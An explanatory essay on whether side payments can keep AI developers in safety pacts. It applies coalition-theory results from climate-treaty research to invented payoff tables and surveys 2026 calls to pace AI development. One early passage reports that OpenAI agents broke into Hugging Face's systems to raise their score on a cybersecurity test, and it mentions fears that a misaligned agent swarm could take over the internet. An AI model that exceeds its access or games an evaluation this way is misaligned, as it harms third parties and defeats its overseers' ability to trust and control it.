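# Side payments among AI developers and the stability of safety pacts

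## What a safety pact is and why a member might leave it

A safety pact is an agreement among AI developers to restrain capability development or to spend more on safety. A developer can restrain itself by training its next model later, holding back a finished one, or waiting before it uses a new model to help build the next. The parties are commercial rivals, and any one of them may do better by leaving while the others stay. One possible remedy is a side payment, or transfer, which is anything of value that one party gives another in return for joining or keeping to the pact, such as cash, a share of profits, equity, or computing power. Economists have long studied the same problem in cartels and environmental treaties, where each party wants the others to keep an agreement that it would rather not keep itself.

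One proposal for AI developers to slow down together, *Coordinated Pausing*, has them stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model. It comes in four versions. The first and weakest relies on public pressure alone. In the second, participating developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they also have one auditor test all their models, and they all pause if any model fails. The fourth and strictest makes running the tests and pausing a legal duty. The second and third versions are safety pacts because they rest on an agreement among developers, while the other two can work without one.

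### The calls for pacing in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, the idea had support inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Pacing means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. That summer, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training.

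On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face agents had also worried him, and he thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He asked for a slower pace rather than a halt to training, hoping to give safety researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

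His plan has three steps. The first, "embedded evaluators", is for each frontier company to give a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. The second, "democratic coordination", is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third, "global coordination", would bring in authoritarian governments, especially China's. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second is the one that would amount to a safety pact. Amodei wrote that some forms of it are "legally challenging" and need government support.

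Other AI leaders agreed quickly, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed at half past twelve. At seven in the evening Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but added that the details needed working through. Altman had hinted at something more formal in an interview the day before. When asked why the heads of the leading companies did not get in a room and work out a plan, he answered, "I think that will happen." But Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, pointed out that it was unclear whether the companies had a full moratorium or a slowdown in mind, and how anyone would monitor it.

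None of this required the companies to slow down. Altman promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, and said it need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks. Neither Amodei's three steps nor the replies that Berkowitz collected include any payment from one developer to another.

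David Sacks, a former Trump official and an influential voice in Silicon Valley, opposed a slowdown because he thought it would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and noted that the company asking for a slower race was currently winning it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

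On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its commitments cover technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, but do not limit how fast the companies develop AI. They are voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase reported by Free Press Journal (2026) in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

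In December the signatories added deadlines. Each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The pledges remain voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord may lead its signatories to spend more on safety, so it is a weak safety pact. As of early December 2026, no agreement among the developers to slow capability growth was public.

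When companies have shown restraint, they have mostly acted alone. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in the week before Amodei's essay to strengthen its safeguards. But Astra was public by November, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on improving the next, and delayed pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI's leaders said that labs should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, and Sacks again spoke of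 regulatory capture, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

### Why a developer holds back less than it would like others to

Restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage. A company that trains its next model six weeks late has to sell an older product in the meantime, and customers and researchers can go elsewhere. The main benefit of restraint is a lower chance of disaster, which everybody shares, including the company's rivals and people who have never used an AI model. Each developer, weighing only its own gains and losses, will therefore hold back less than the developers would jointly prefer. A developer whose rivals are already holding back has a further temptation to press ahead, because it benefits from the lower risk from their restraint and can also take their customers.

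The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described each company as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated than if everyone defected. Some of the companies' own writing fits this description. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects to slow or pause its work, provided that its closest rivals do the same and their restraint can be verified. Such a company is willing to join a pact but not to hold back alone.

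Similarly, Anthropic imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself, while Amodei wants the law to impose one of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. The difference may have other explanations, such as wanting to try the procedure on a small scale first, but a company that finds restraint worthwhile only when its rivals share it would behave much like this.

Amodei is more hopeful about competition. He argues that a company can start a "race to the top", because good safety practice attracts researchers and customers, and rivals then copy it to win them back. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them, and Amodei reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. To the extent that this works, a company that restrains itself recovers some of what it loses by doing so. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's new limits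 either. Parekh relays a Reuters report that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. But that was only one morning's trading, the price had dipped below its level at the company's stock-market launch during the week before, and the limits were mild.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the more basic objection to the race to the top that Anthropic influences other companies by competing at the frontier, and so encourages them to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practice. A company might well attract recruits by publishing its safety research or admitting evaluators, but it seems less likely to attract them by letting a rival build the better model, which a pact to slow down may require.

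### Members, outsiders and the worth of a pact

Coalition theory, the branch of game theory that studies which groups form and hold together, gives a precise way to describe the temptation to leave a pact. Developers that have joined the pact are members, and the rest are outsiders. Each developer's payoff includes its profits and the value it places on a lower risk of disaster. The worth of a pact is its members' total payoff, given what the outsiders do. A member's outside option is the payoff it would get if it alone left and the remaining members kept their pact.

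A pact's membership is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). A pact can satisfy either condition without the other. For example, a member may gain by leaving even when no outsider would gain by joining.

The value of an AI safety pact depends heavily on what the outsiders do. If they race ahead, the members lose customers to them, and some of the danger that the members gave up revenue to avoid comes back. Amodei, as quoted by Berkowitz, concedes that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones; beyond that, developers outside the arrangement pull ahead. Sacks's objection rests on a more pessimistic estimate of that lead. A pact among American developers could thus be worth a lot if Chinese developers also slowed, and very little if they sped up, even if its members acted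 the same way in both cases.

The simplest models in coalition theory assign each possible group of players one number, its worth, however the remaining players organise themselves. A partition function suits AI developers better. It takes a complete division of the developers into groups (a partition), where a developer on its own counts as a group of one, and gives the worth of every group under that division. The same group can then have a different worth under a different division. Three developers can divide in five ways, and six developers, as many as signed the White House accord, can divide in 203.

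### An example with three developers

Suppose there are only three developers: L, the leader; M, in the middle; and F, the furthest behind. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and have no unit. The five rows cover the five possible divisions.

| Who is in the pact | Payoff of the members | Payoff of the outsiders | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | L 50, M 30, F 10 | 90 |
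| L, M and F | L 50, M 42, F 28 | – | 120 |
| M and F (L has left) | 44 together | L 56 | 100 |
| L and F (M has left) | 66 together | M 36 | 102 |
| L and M (F has left) | 88 together | F 20 | 108 |

The pact of all three is worth 120, which is 30 more than the developers get in total with no pact. An outsider also benefits when the other two restrain themselves. L gets 50 if nobody has a pact and 56 if M and F have one, although it holds back in neither case. Likewise, M goes from 30 to 36 and F from 10 to 20. The pact's members cannot keep this part of the benefit for themselves. The model uses a partition function because what L is worth on its own depends on whether M and F have a pact.

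To test the pact of all three for internal stability, compare what each member gets inside with its outside option:

- L gets 50 as a member and 56 if it leaves, so it gains 6 by leaving.
- M gets 42 as a member and 36 if it leaves, so it would lose 6.
- F gets 28 as a member and 20 if it leaves, so it would lose 8.

Only L gains by leaving, so the game is milder than a prisoner's dilemma, in which all three would want to defect. The pact is still not internally stable, because internal stability requires that no member gains by leaving.

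Once L has left, it has no reason to return, since it would go from 56 back to 50. M and F get 44 together if they carry on without L and 40 (30 + 10) if they give up, so they can divide the 44 in a way that leaves both better off than with no pact. The smaller pact is therefore externally stable, and with a suitable division it is internally stable too. The developers could stay in this arrangement permanently, with the most advanced of them unrestrained and a total of 100 instead of the 120 they could have had.

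M and F might try to prevent this by threatening to drop their own restraint if L leaves. L would then get 50, the same as it gets as a member, so it would gain nothing by leaving. But once L had left, carrying out the threat would reduce M and F's combined payoff by 4, so L has reason to doubt that they would do it. The definition of the outside option reflects this doubt by assuming that the remaining members keep their pact.

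L's payoff is 50 both in the full pact and with no pact. A leader in this position has no reason to oppose a pact and may sincerely welcome one, but it will still want to leave once the others begin to hold back. The endorsements of September 2026 are therefore weak evidence about which companies would stay in a pact, and weakest for whichever company is ahead. If L leaves, it gains 6, while the joint payoff of M and F falls by 26, from 70 to 44, so M and F have good reason to pay L to stay.

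## When a pact can afford to keep every member

In the three-developer example, L would gain 6 by leaving the pact of all three, while M would lose 6 by leaving and F would lose 8. M and F could give up as much as 14 between them before either preferred to leave. L needs only 6 to stay, so with these invented numbers there is enough money to keep everyone in. The same comparison works for a pact of any size, and economists who study climate treaties have turned it into a general condition.

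### The condition

Call the pact S, its worth W(S), and the outside option of a member i Oᵢ(S). The pact has potential internal stability if

W(S) ≥ Σ Oᵢ(S)

where the sum runs over all the members. The surplus, σ(S), is the left side minus the right side, so the condition holds when the surplus is zero or more.

The condition is necessary because a member stays only if it gets at least its outside option. If every member stays, their payoffs add up to at least the sum of the outside options, and those payoffs must come out of the pact's worth, W(S). The condition is also sufficient because, if W(S) covers that sum, the members can give each member the value of its outside option and divide the rest however they like, so none gains by leaving.

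A pact that meets the condition can afford to keep every member, but it can still break up if its members divide the total badly. Suppose L, M and F divided their 120 in proportion to the 50, 30 and 10 they would get with no pact. F would get only 13.33, less than the 20 it can get by leaving, even though the division might look fair.

*An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009) shows the same problem with well-known division rules in a four-player example. The best pact that can afford to keep every member has three members and gives the four players a total of 13⅓. Under the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution to the groups it could belong to, no arrangement is stable, not even having no pact. Nash bargaining gives each player what it would get with no pact, plus a share of the joint gain. With equal shares,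 it does no better than the Shapley value. With one set of unequal shares, it stabilises only a two-player pact, for a total of 8.

### Eyckmans and Finus's sharing scheme

Their own scheme starts from the outside options. Each member gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus:

payoff of member i = Oᵢ(S) + λᵢ × σ(S)

The weights λᵢ are non-negative, add up to 1, and can be interpreted as the members' bargaining power. Eyckmans and Finus call the scheme "almost ideal" because it can hold together only affordable pacts, and a pact of all the players is often not affordable.

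In the three-developer example, the outside options are 56, 36 and 20. They add up to 112 against a worth of 120, so the surplus is 8. With equal weights, each developer gets a third of it:

| | Payoff in the pact before payments | Outside option | Payoff after payments | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 50 | 56 | 58.67 | receives 8.67 |
| M | 42 | 36 | 38.67 | pays 3.33 |
| F | 28 | 20 | 22.67 | pays 5.33 |
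| Total | 120 | 112 | 120 | |

Although F is furthest behind, it pays more than M because it would lose more by leaving. Other weights would change the payments. If L took the whole surplus, it would end up with 64, and M and F would get only the value of their outside options. If F took the whole surplus, it would pay nothing, and M would pay L 6. All three developers would stay in either case.

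A member's outside option, the payoff it would get by leaving, depends on who else is in the pact. If L left a pact with M alone, no pact would remain and L would get 50. If L left the pact of all three, it would still benefit from the restraint of M and F, and would get 56. M's outside option likewise rises from 30 to 36 when F joins L and M. Each new member makes the existing ones more expensive to keep, so a large pact can be unaffordable even when it is worth more than the smaller pacts inside it.

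Other economists reached similar results at about the same time. Weikard (2005), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, introduced a sharing rule that stabilises every cartel that any such rule could stabilise. Carraro, Eyckmans and Finus (2005), in *Optimal Transfers and Participation Decisions in International Environmental Agreements*, designed climate treaty payments funded both by the treaty's members and from outside it.

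### Which pacts the scheme makes stable

Under the scheme, no member gains by leaving an affordable pact. If an outsider joins, its outside option in the enlarged pact is exactly what it gets now, since in both cases it stands alone while the others keep their pact. Joining would give it that amount plus its share of the enlarged pact's surplus, so it gains only if that surplus is positive. Most of what Eyckmans and Finus prove follows from this.

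The weights therefore don't affect which pacts are stable. Whether a member leaves or an outsider joins depends only on whether a surplus is positive or negative, and the surplus is the same whatever weights the developers choose, so they can argue about how to divide it without endangering the pact. The joining developer's weight must be above zero, though, or it would only break even. In the example, the pact of all three is the only stable arrangement, because its surplus is positive and so the third developer would want to join any pact of two.

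The scheme also guarantees that some stable arrangement exists. If no two developers would gain by forming a pact, having no pact is stable. Otherwise, some pair has a positive surplus, and neither member gains by leaving. If an outsider gains by joining them, the group of three also has a positive surplus, so it too is internally stable. The pact can keep growing this way until no outsider gains by joining or every developer is a member, and it is then stable.

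The most useful result is that, under two assumptions, the scheme makes the best affordable pact stable. The best affordable pact is the one with the highest total payoff for all developers, members and outsiders together. The first assumption is positive externalities: when a pact grows, no remaining outsider loses and at least one gains. The second is superadditivity: when a developer joins, it and the existing members together get at least as much as they did before. Suppose an outsider would gain by joining the best affordable pact. The enlarged pact would also be affordable, and its members would together get at least as much as before, as would the remaining outsiders. Its total payoff would therefore be at least as high. It cannot be higher, because no affordable pact has a higher total than the best one. If the two totals are equal, at least one of the tied pacts is stable.

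The first version of Eyckmans and Finus's paper (2004) assumed both superadditivity and positive externalities. The 2009 version and *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules* (Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi, 2012) keep only positive externalities. But the result fails without superadditivity. Suppose that the best pact has two members and is worth 100, that the third developer gets 10 outside it, and that a pact of all three would be worth only 105. If no member's outside option in the larger pact is above 10, that pact has a surplus of at least 75. The outsider then gains by joining, although the total falls from 110 to 105. The later proofs fail in this case because they use the old members' payoffs in the smaller pact as their outside options in the larger one.

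An AI safety pact probably has positive externalities, since outsiders share in the lower risk. Superadditivity is less certain. Eyckmans and Finus point to output cartels, in which outsiders produce more when the members cut back, which can leave the members of a small cartel worse off. Two AI developers that slow down while a third speeds up could also end up worse off. A pact of all the developers avoids this problem because no outsider is left to speed up.

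A pact could also harm outsiders, for instance if its members shared research only with each other. Leaving is then much less attractive, because a developer that leaves faces a stronger group of rivals. Building on a result of Weikard's, Eyckmans and colleagues show that the pact of all players is then the only stable one, provided that superadditivity holds and this pact has the highest total payoff.

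### When the leader costs too much

Now suppose L would get 66 rather than 56 by leaving, and every other number stays the same. The outside options add up to 66 + 36 + 20 = 122, but the pact is still worth 120, so no way of dividing that among the three developers keeps them all in.

M and F would still like L to stay. If they paid L enough to bring it up to 66, they would have 54 left between them, compared with 44 if L left. But M needs 36 to stay and F needs 20, a total of 56, so at least one of them would then gain by leaving. Tulkens (2014), in *Internal vs. Core Coalitional Stability in the Environmental Externality Game*, draws a similar case, in which the others could meet any one player's demand but not all the demands together. The outside options can add up to more than the pact is worth because the developers could never collect them all at once, since L would get its 66 only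 if M and F showed restraint, and M would get its 36 only if L and F did.

All three pacts of two developers remain affordable. The total for all three developers is 102 if L and F have a pact, 108 if L and M do, and 110 if M and F do. The best affordable pact is therefore between M and F, without the leader. It is stable because L would have to accept less than 66 to join. But the other two pairs are also stable under the scheme, and the theory does not determine which of the three will form.

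These totals also leave out everyone except the developers. The public might well prefer the pact of L and M, which restrains the most advanced developer, even though the developers do slightly better when L is free to press ahead.

When the full pact is unaffordable, the loss depends heavily on which smaller pact replaces it. *Optimal and Stable International Climate Agreements* (Eyckmans and Tulkens, 2005) reports simulations with a climate model that divides the world into six regions. One affordable coalition, made up of Japan, the European Union and the former Soviet Union, roughly matches the countries that accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol. It closes only 2.9% of the welfare gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. The best affordable coalition, made up of the United States, the European Union, China and the "rest of the world" region, closes 94.5%. Both coalitions can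 be stable, so stability alone is a poor guide to how much good an agreement does. In this model, leaving out two regions can sacrifice little welfare. An AI pact without the leading developer could lose much more, if the leader's models are the main source of danger.

### External funding

With L's outside option at 66, the full pact is 2 short, so it needs at least 2 from an external funder. L needs 16 to get from 50 to 66, of which M would pay 6, F would pay 8 and the funder would pay 2. Each developer would then have exactly its outside option, so a careful funder would pay a little more to give each a positive reason to stay.

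The sum required for any pact is

Σ Oᵢ(S) − W(S)

if this is positive, and nothing otherwise. Working it out for one pact takes the pact's worth and one outside option for each member, so a pact of six developers needs seven numbers. Finding out which pact would be best to fund takes more work, because six developers could form 57 different pacts of two or more members.

The funder has to stop paying if a member leaves. A grant that L could keep after leaving would raise L's payoff equally inside and outside the pact, so it would not affect whether L stays. Under the cheapest arrangement, the funder pays only while all the members stay.

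In the example, the funder's payment of 2 raises the developers' total payoff, excluding that payment, from 110 to 120. The funder should compare its cost with what it gains from the wider pact. A government might gain a lot, because its citizens also face a lower risk of disaster, a benefit not counted in the developers' payoffs. A foundation concerned with AI risk has a similar reason to pay, but probably less money. Governments can also order their own developers to slow down, so a payment may be most useful for a developer that the paying government cannot regulate. That payment is also likely to be the hardest to defend politically, because the money would go to a foreign company. If several governments would benefit, each would prefer that another pay, so they face the same free-rider problem as the developers.

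The climate research gives some reason to think payments can widen an agreement considerably. Carraro and colleagues found that suitable transfers might bring almost all countries into a treaty that none of them would want to leave. But Eyckmans and Finus describe a more modest result from the same research, in which the sharing scheme could stabilise coalitions of at most four of the six regions.

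### Known payoffs and transferable value

The analysis so far has assumed that everyone knows the payoffs. In *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, Dellink, Finus and Olieman (2005) warn that findings about the stability of climate coalitions are usually very sensitive to uncertainty about costs and benefits. They propose a measure, "stability likelihood", to account for this uncertainty. The uncertainty is surely larger for AI, since a developer's payoff includes the value it places on a lower risk of a disaster that has never happened.

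The weights matter once the payoffs are uncertain. In the original example with equal weights, L gets 58.67 in the pact. Its outside option is estimated at 56, so L will leave if that estimate is too low by more than 2.67, which is less than 5%. Giving L the whole surplus would raise this margin to 8 but leave M and F with none. A pact with only a small surplus is therefore fragile, and members who want it to last should give most of the surplus to whoever has the least certain outside option.

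Developers also know more about their own prospects than others do, and the scheme rewards a high outside option, so they have a reason to exaggerate it. If L, M and F each overstated theirs by 3, the sum would be 121, and an affordable pact would look unaffordable. The members might give up on it, or a government might pay to fill a gap that did not exist. Checking these claims would require seeing each company's plans and unreleased models, and rivals are usually the last people a company wants to show those to.

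The condition also assumes that value can be transferred without loss, so that when one developer gives up 1, the recipient gains 1. This is roughly true of cash. But F may value the pact at 28 mainly because it lowers the risk of disaster, and F cannot transfer that benefit to L as payment. It would have to find the money elsewhere, and the developer furthest behind may have little to spare.

Payments in kind can also lose value, because a rival's shares or spare computing power may be worth less to L than they cost M and F. In the original example, M and F can give up 14 and L needs 6, so the pact survives if at least about 43% of the value reaches L. If L's outside option is 66, L needs 16, and 14 is too little even if no value is lost.

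### Departures by more than one member

Internal stability tests only whether a single member would leave, but two developers could leave together. In the original example, L and M get a combined 97.33 under equal weights and would get only 88 in a pact of their own. The other pairs would also lose by leaving.

That is partly luck. If a pact of L and M were worth 99 instead of 88, the outside options and the surplus of the full pact would not change, and the scheme would still rule out departures by one developer. But L and M could gain 1.67 by leaving together. To prevent this, F could receive at most an eighth of the surplus, which would leave it with no more than 21. So once groups can leave, not every choice of weights works. Tulkens argues that, in the environmental games he studies, some division can satisfy both tests if the pact of all players is affordable.

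Eyckmans and Finus also simplify by allowing only one pact at a time. This makes no difference with three developers, but 145 of the 203 ways to divide six developers have two or more pacts, such as an American pact beside a Chinese one. A member's outside option would then depend on how the rival pact responded to the member's departure, a problem Eyckmans and Finus leave for later research.

The condition also doesn't cover a member that stays in the pact and secretly breaks it. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* (Finus 2008) distinguishes the temptation not to join from the temptation not to comply after joining, and notes that most models of membership assume compliance. A developer that cheats can collect its side payment and still race ahead, so a payment large enough to stop it from leaving may not be large enough to stop it from cheating.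 The models also treat joining as a single decision. *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink 2008) found that the optimal transfer rule is no longer optimal when the parties can renegotiate.

### What the other members do after a departure

A member's outside option is its payoff from leaving while everyone else stays. If the others would abandon the pact when it left, leaving is worth less, and a smaller payment is enough to keep it in. The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assume the others would do this in their theory of climate agreements, which uses a version of the core, a standard idea in game theory. In their version, a division of the full pact's value is stable if no group could do better by leaving, given that all the remaining players would then act alone.

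Under this assumption, L would get 50 by leaving, because M and F would drop their restraint. M would get 30 by leaving and F would get 10. The pairs would get 88, 66 or 44, as before. The original payoffs of 50, 42 and 28 give each developer and each pair at least as much as they would get by leaving, so the pact of all three would hold without any payment. Raising L's outside option from 56 to 66 changes nothing, because L could not leave and still benefit from the restraint of M and F.

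Tulkens explains that the members cannot cover all the outside options if an outsider benefits a lot from the others' pact, whereas the Chander and Tulkens core does not depend on the size of that benefit. The core therefore offers a stable solution in many more cases.

The two approaches also lead to different payments. Chander and Tulkens give each player what it would get without cooperation, plus a share of the total gain from cooperating. When Eyckmans and Tulkens applied this rule to the Kyoto coalition, the former Soviet Union received enough to stay, but Japan had to pay so much that it would have done better by leaving while the other two kept cooperating. The Eyckmans and Finus scheme kept all three in the coalition.

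Finus doubts that the core is realistic. Abandoning all cooperation is a very severe punishment, and the threat to do so may not be credible if the remaining members would do better by continuing to cooperate, as M and F would in the example. A theory in which only a pact of everybody can be stable also does little to explain why real environmental agreements so often leave countries out.

Against this, Eyckmans and Tulkens cite an argument by Chander that members who look further ahead would choose to dissolve the smaller pact. M and F might accept 40 instead of 44 for a while if they expected L to come back, since L's return would give them 70 between them. De Zeeuw (2005) notes in *Dynamic Effects on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* that when players are farsighted in this way, both large and small coalitions can be stable.

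AI developers may fit Chander and Tulkens's assumption better than countries in a climate treaty do. The developer quoted in Lawfare expects to hold back only if its closest rivals do the same. If M and F took that position toward L, they would stop holding back once L left, so L would gain little by leaving. A payment that covers L's full outside option works whether or not M and F would carry out this threat, but a smaller payment works only if L believes they would. The threat is also weaker if L is already far ahead, because L may then have little to fear from M and F racing again.

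## What differences among developers do to the payments

In the three-developer example, payments work because L would gain by leaving while M and F would lose. Developers that are exactly alike have no such difference to use. Suppose a pact worth W has n identical members, each with the outside option O. If an equal share is too little to keep a member, then

W/n < O, and so W < nO.

nO is the sum of the outside options, so the pact cannot afford to keep everyone. Any payment that brings one member up to O pushes another further below it.

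### How many identical members will stay

Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, study agreements to provide a public good, which benefits everybody no matter who provides it. Restraint by AI developers is a public good if it lowers the risk of disaster for all of them. In the simplest version of their model, each unit of restraint by any developer is worth 1 to every developer, and restraint of q units costs the developer exercising it q²/2.

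A developer on its own restrains itself by 1, because any more would cost it more than it gains. In a pact of m members, each restrains itself by m, because the members count the benefit to all of them. If one leaves, its restraint falls from m to 1, and that of each remaining member falls from m to m − 1. The leaver loses 2(m − 1) in benefits and saves (m² − 1)/2 in costs. In a pact of three, both come to 4, so a member gains nothing by leaving. In a pact of four, a member that leaves loses 6 and saves 7.5, so it does better by leaving.

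In this model, a stable pact of identical developers can therefore have at most three members, however many developers are in the industry. Other assumptions about costs and benefits give similarly small numbers. One example in *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004) allows only two members, and *International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018) summarises earlier research that mostly puts the limit between two and four. A pact of three achieves two-thirds of the possible gain in the developers' total payoff when the industry has four developers, but 32% when it has six and only 12% when it has ten.

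Identical developers can ask less of each other instead. If a pact of all four requires 3 units of restraint from each member rather than 4, each gets 7.5. A member that left would get 7.25, assuming the other three scaled back their restraint in proportion. All four therefore stay, and their total payoff is 30, compared with 26 for the more ambitious pact of three. Finus argues in *Modesty Pays* that a weaker agreement can do more good if enough additional parties join it.

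### Members that commit to stay

In 1993, the economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco suggested a different way around the problem, in which some members commit to stay regardless of what they could gain by leaving, and then pay outsiders to join.

Suppose three of the four developers make this commitment and the pact returns to its full ambition. With only three members, each member gets 5.5, while the fourth developer gets 9.5 outside the pact. If the fourth joined, each of the four would get 8, so it would need another 1.5 to match what it gets outside. The three can each pay it 0.5 and keep 7.5, which is 2 more than they get without it.

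But the payment also makes leaving more attractive to the three that made it. In the pact of three, a member got 5.5 whether it stayed or left. Now it gets 7.5 by staying and would get 9.5 by leaving, because the other three would keep restraining themselves. The arrangement therefore lasts only if the commitment is strong enough to keep members from leaving for the extra 2.

Finus objects that the result follows almost trivially from the assumption. If some countries will cooperate no matter what, it is hardly surprising that they can pay others to cooperate. Carraro and Siniscalco themselves pointed out that the assumption also conflicts with the idea of an agreement that holds without anyone to enforce it.

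For an AI developer, such a commitment would have to rest on something outside the model, such as a law or a company charter that is hard to amend. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its six-week delay show that a developer will sometimes hold back alone. But Anthropic set both limits itself, and each time it gave up far less than the market share it might lose in a real slowdown.

### Which differences help

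Payments can do much more when the members have unequal stakes. In another illustrative example, the four developers and their costs stay the same, but a unit of restraint is worth 2.5 to developer A and only 0.5 to each of B, C and D. The four values still add up to 4, so the pact of all four requires the same restraint as before and is again worth 32.

| | Payoff in the pact before payments | Outside option |
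|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 14.375 |
| B, C and D, each | 0 | 5.375 |
| Total | 32 | 30.5 |

When the developers were identical, their outside options totaled 38, which was 6 more than the pact was worth. When they differ, the outside options total 30.5, leaving a surplus of 1.5. B, C and D would leave if nobody paid them. A would lose 17.625 by leaving, so it can pay the total of 16.125 that the other three need to stay.

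The outside options are lower because B, C and D care less about restraint and so gain less from free-riding on it. Finus and McGinty add an explanation based on costs. Before there is a pact, A restrains itself by 2.5 and the others by only 0.5, although the next unit of restraint would cost them much less than it would cost A. A pact can shift restraint to the developers for whom it costs least. Only members share in that saving, whereas outsiders also benefit from the lower risk.

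Differences in cost alone do not help in this way. If every developer has the same stake, each already restrains itself until the next unit of restraint costs it as much as it costs everyone else, so a pact saves nothing by shifting restraint between developers. Finus and McGinty show that in this case the stable pact still has three members, even with the best possible payments and however much the costs differ. Unequal costs can make full cooperation far more valuable, but the gains still don't cover the payments needed to keep every developer in the pact.

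The stakes must also be very unequal. When costs are equal, the sum of the squares of the members' shares in the total stake must be at least 0.4 for a pact of four and 0.44 for a pact of six, and this threshold approaches 0.5 as the pact grows. Economists use the same index to measure market concentration. In a pact of six where five members have equal small stakes, the sixth would need about 65% of the total.

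A large pact can occasionally hold without payments. Finus and McGinty give an example with ten players, two of whom together have 84% of the stake and can contribute at less than a thousandth of the others' cost. These two make nearly all the contributions and get nearly all the benefit, so nobody wants to leave. If the players with the most at stake find restraint expensive, a pact without payments has fewer than three members. Payments can achieve the most in this case, and Finus and McGinty think climate change resembles it, because rich countries want emission cuts that poorer countries could make more cheaply.

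Earlier work pointed in the same direction. Scott Barrett argued in 2001 that payments and differences among countries complement each other. Diamantoudi and colleagues report that Matthew McGinty found in 2007 that differences could enlarge a coalition whose members paid each other through a permit system. They also describe a 2010 study by Cristina Fuentes-Albero and Santiago Rubio, who divided countries into two types and found that the differences had no important effect without payments, but that with payments, cooperation increased as the differences grew. Finus and McGinty changed the subtitle of their paper from "Diversity Pays!" to "Diversity may pay!" by the time it appeared in a journal in 2019.

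### A large pact that achieves little

Diamantoudi and colleagues simulate a world with equal numbers of two types of country, one of which suffers much more from pollution than the other. High-damage countries pay low-damage countries to join an agreement. The payments can bring in every low-damage country, even when there are 100 of them, but the agreement never includes more than two high-damage countries.

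The resulting agreement has many members but barely reduces emissions. In an example with 100 countries of each type, an agreement with two payers and 100 recipients cuts global emissions by only 0.3% relative to an agreement between two high-damage countries without payments. With the same numbers, the paper's formula for full cooperation gives a cut of about 23%. The agreement also requires the two types to differ enormously. In this example, the same pollution does more than 36,000 times as much harm to a payer as to a recipient.

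The other 98 high-damage countries stay out because they benefit from the agreement without paying for it. This is compatible with Finus and McGinty's result, because in their most favourable cases one or two players hold most of the total stake, so hardly anyone else could pay instead. Here, a hundred high-damage countries differ greatly from the rest but are identical to each other, so payments cannot stop them from free-riding on one another.

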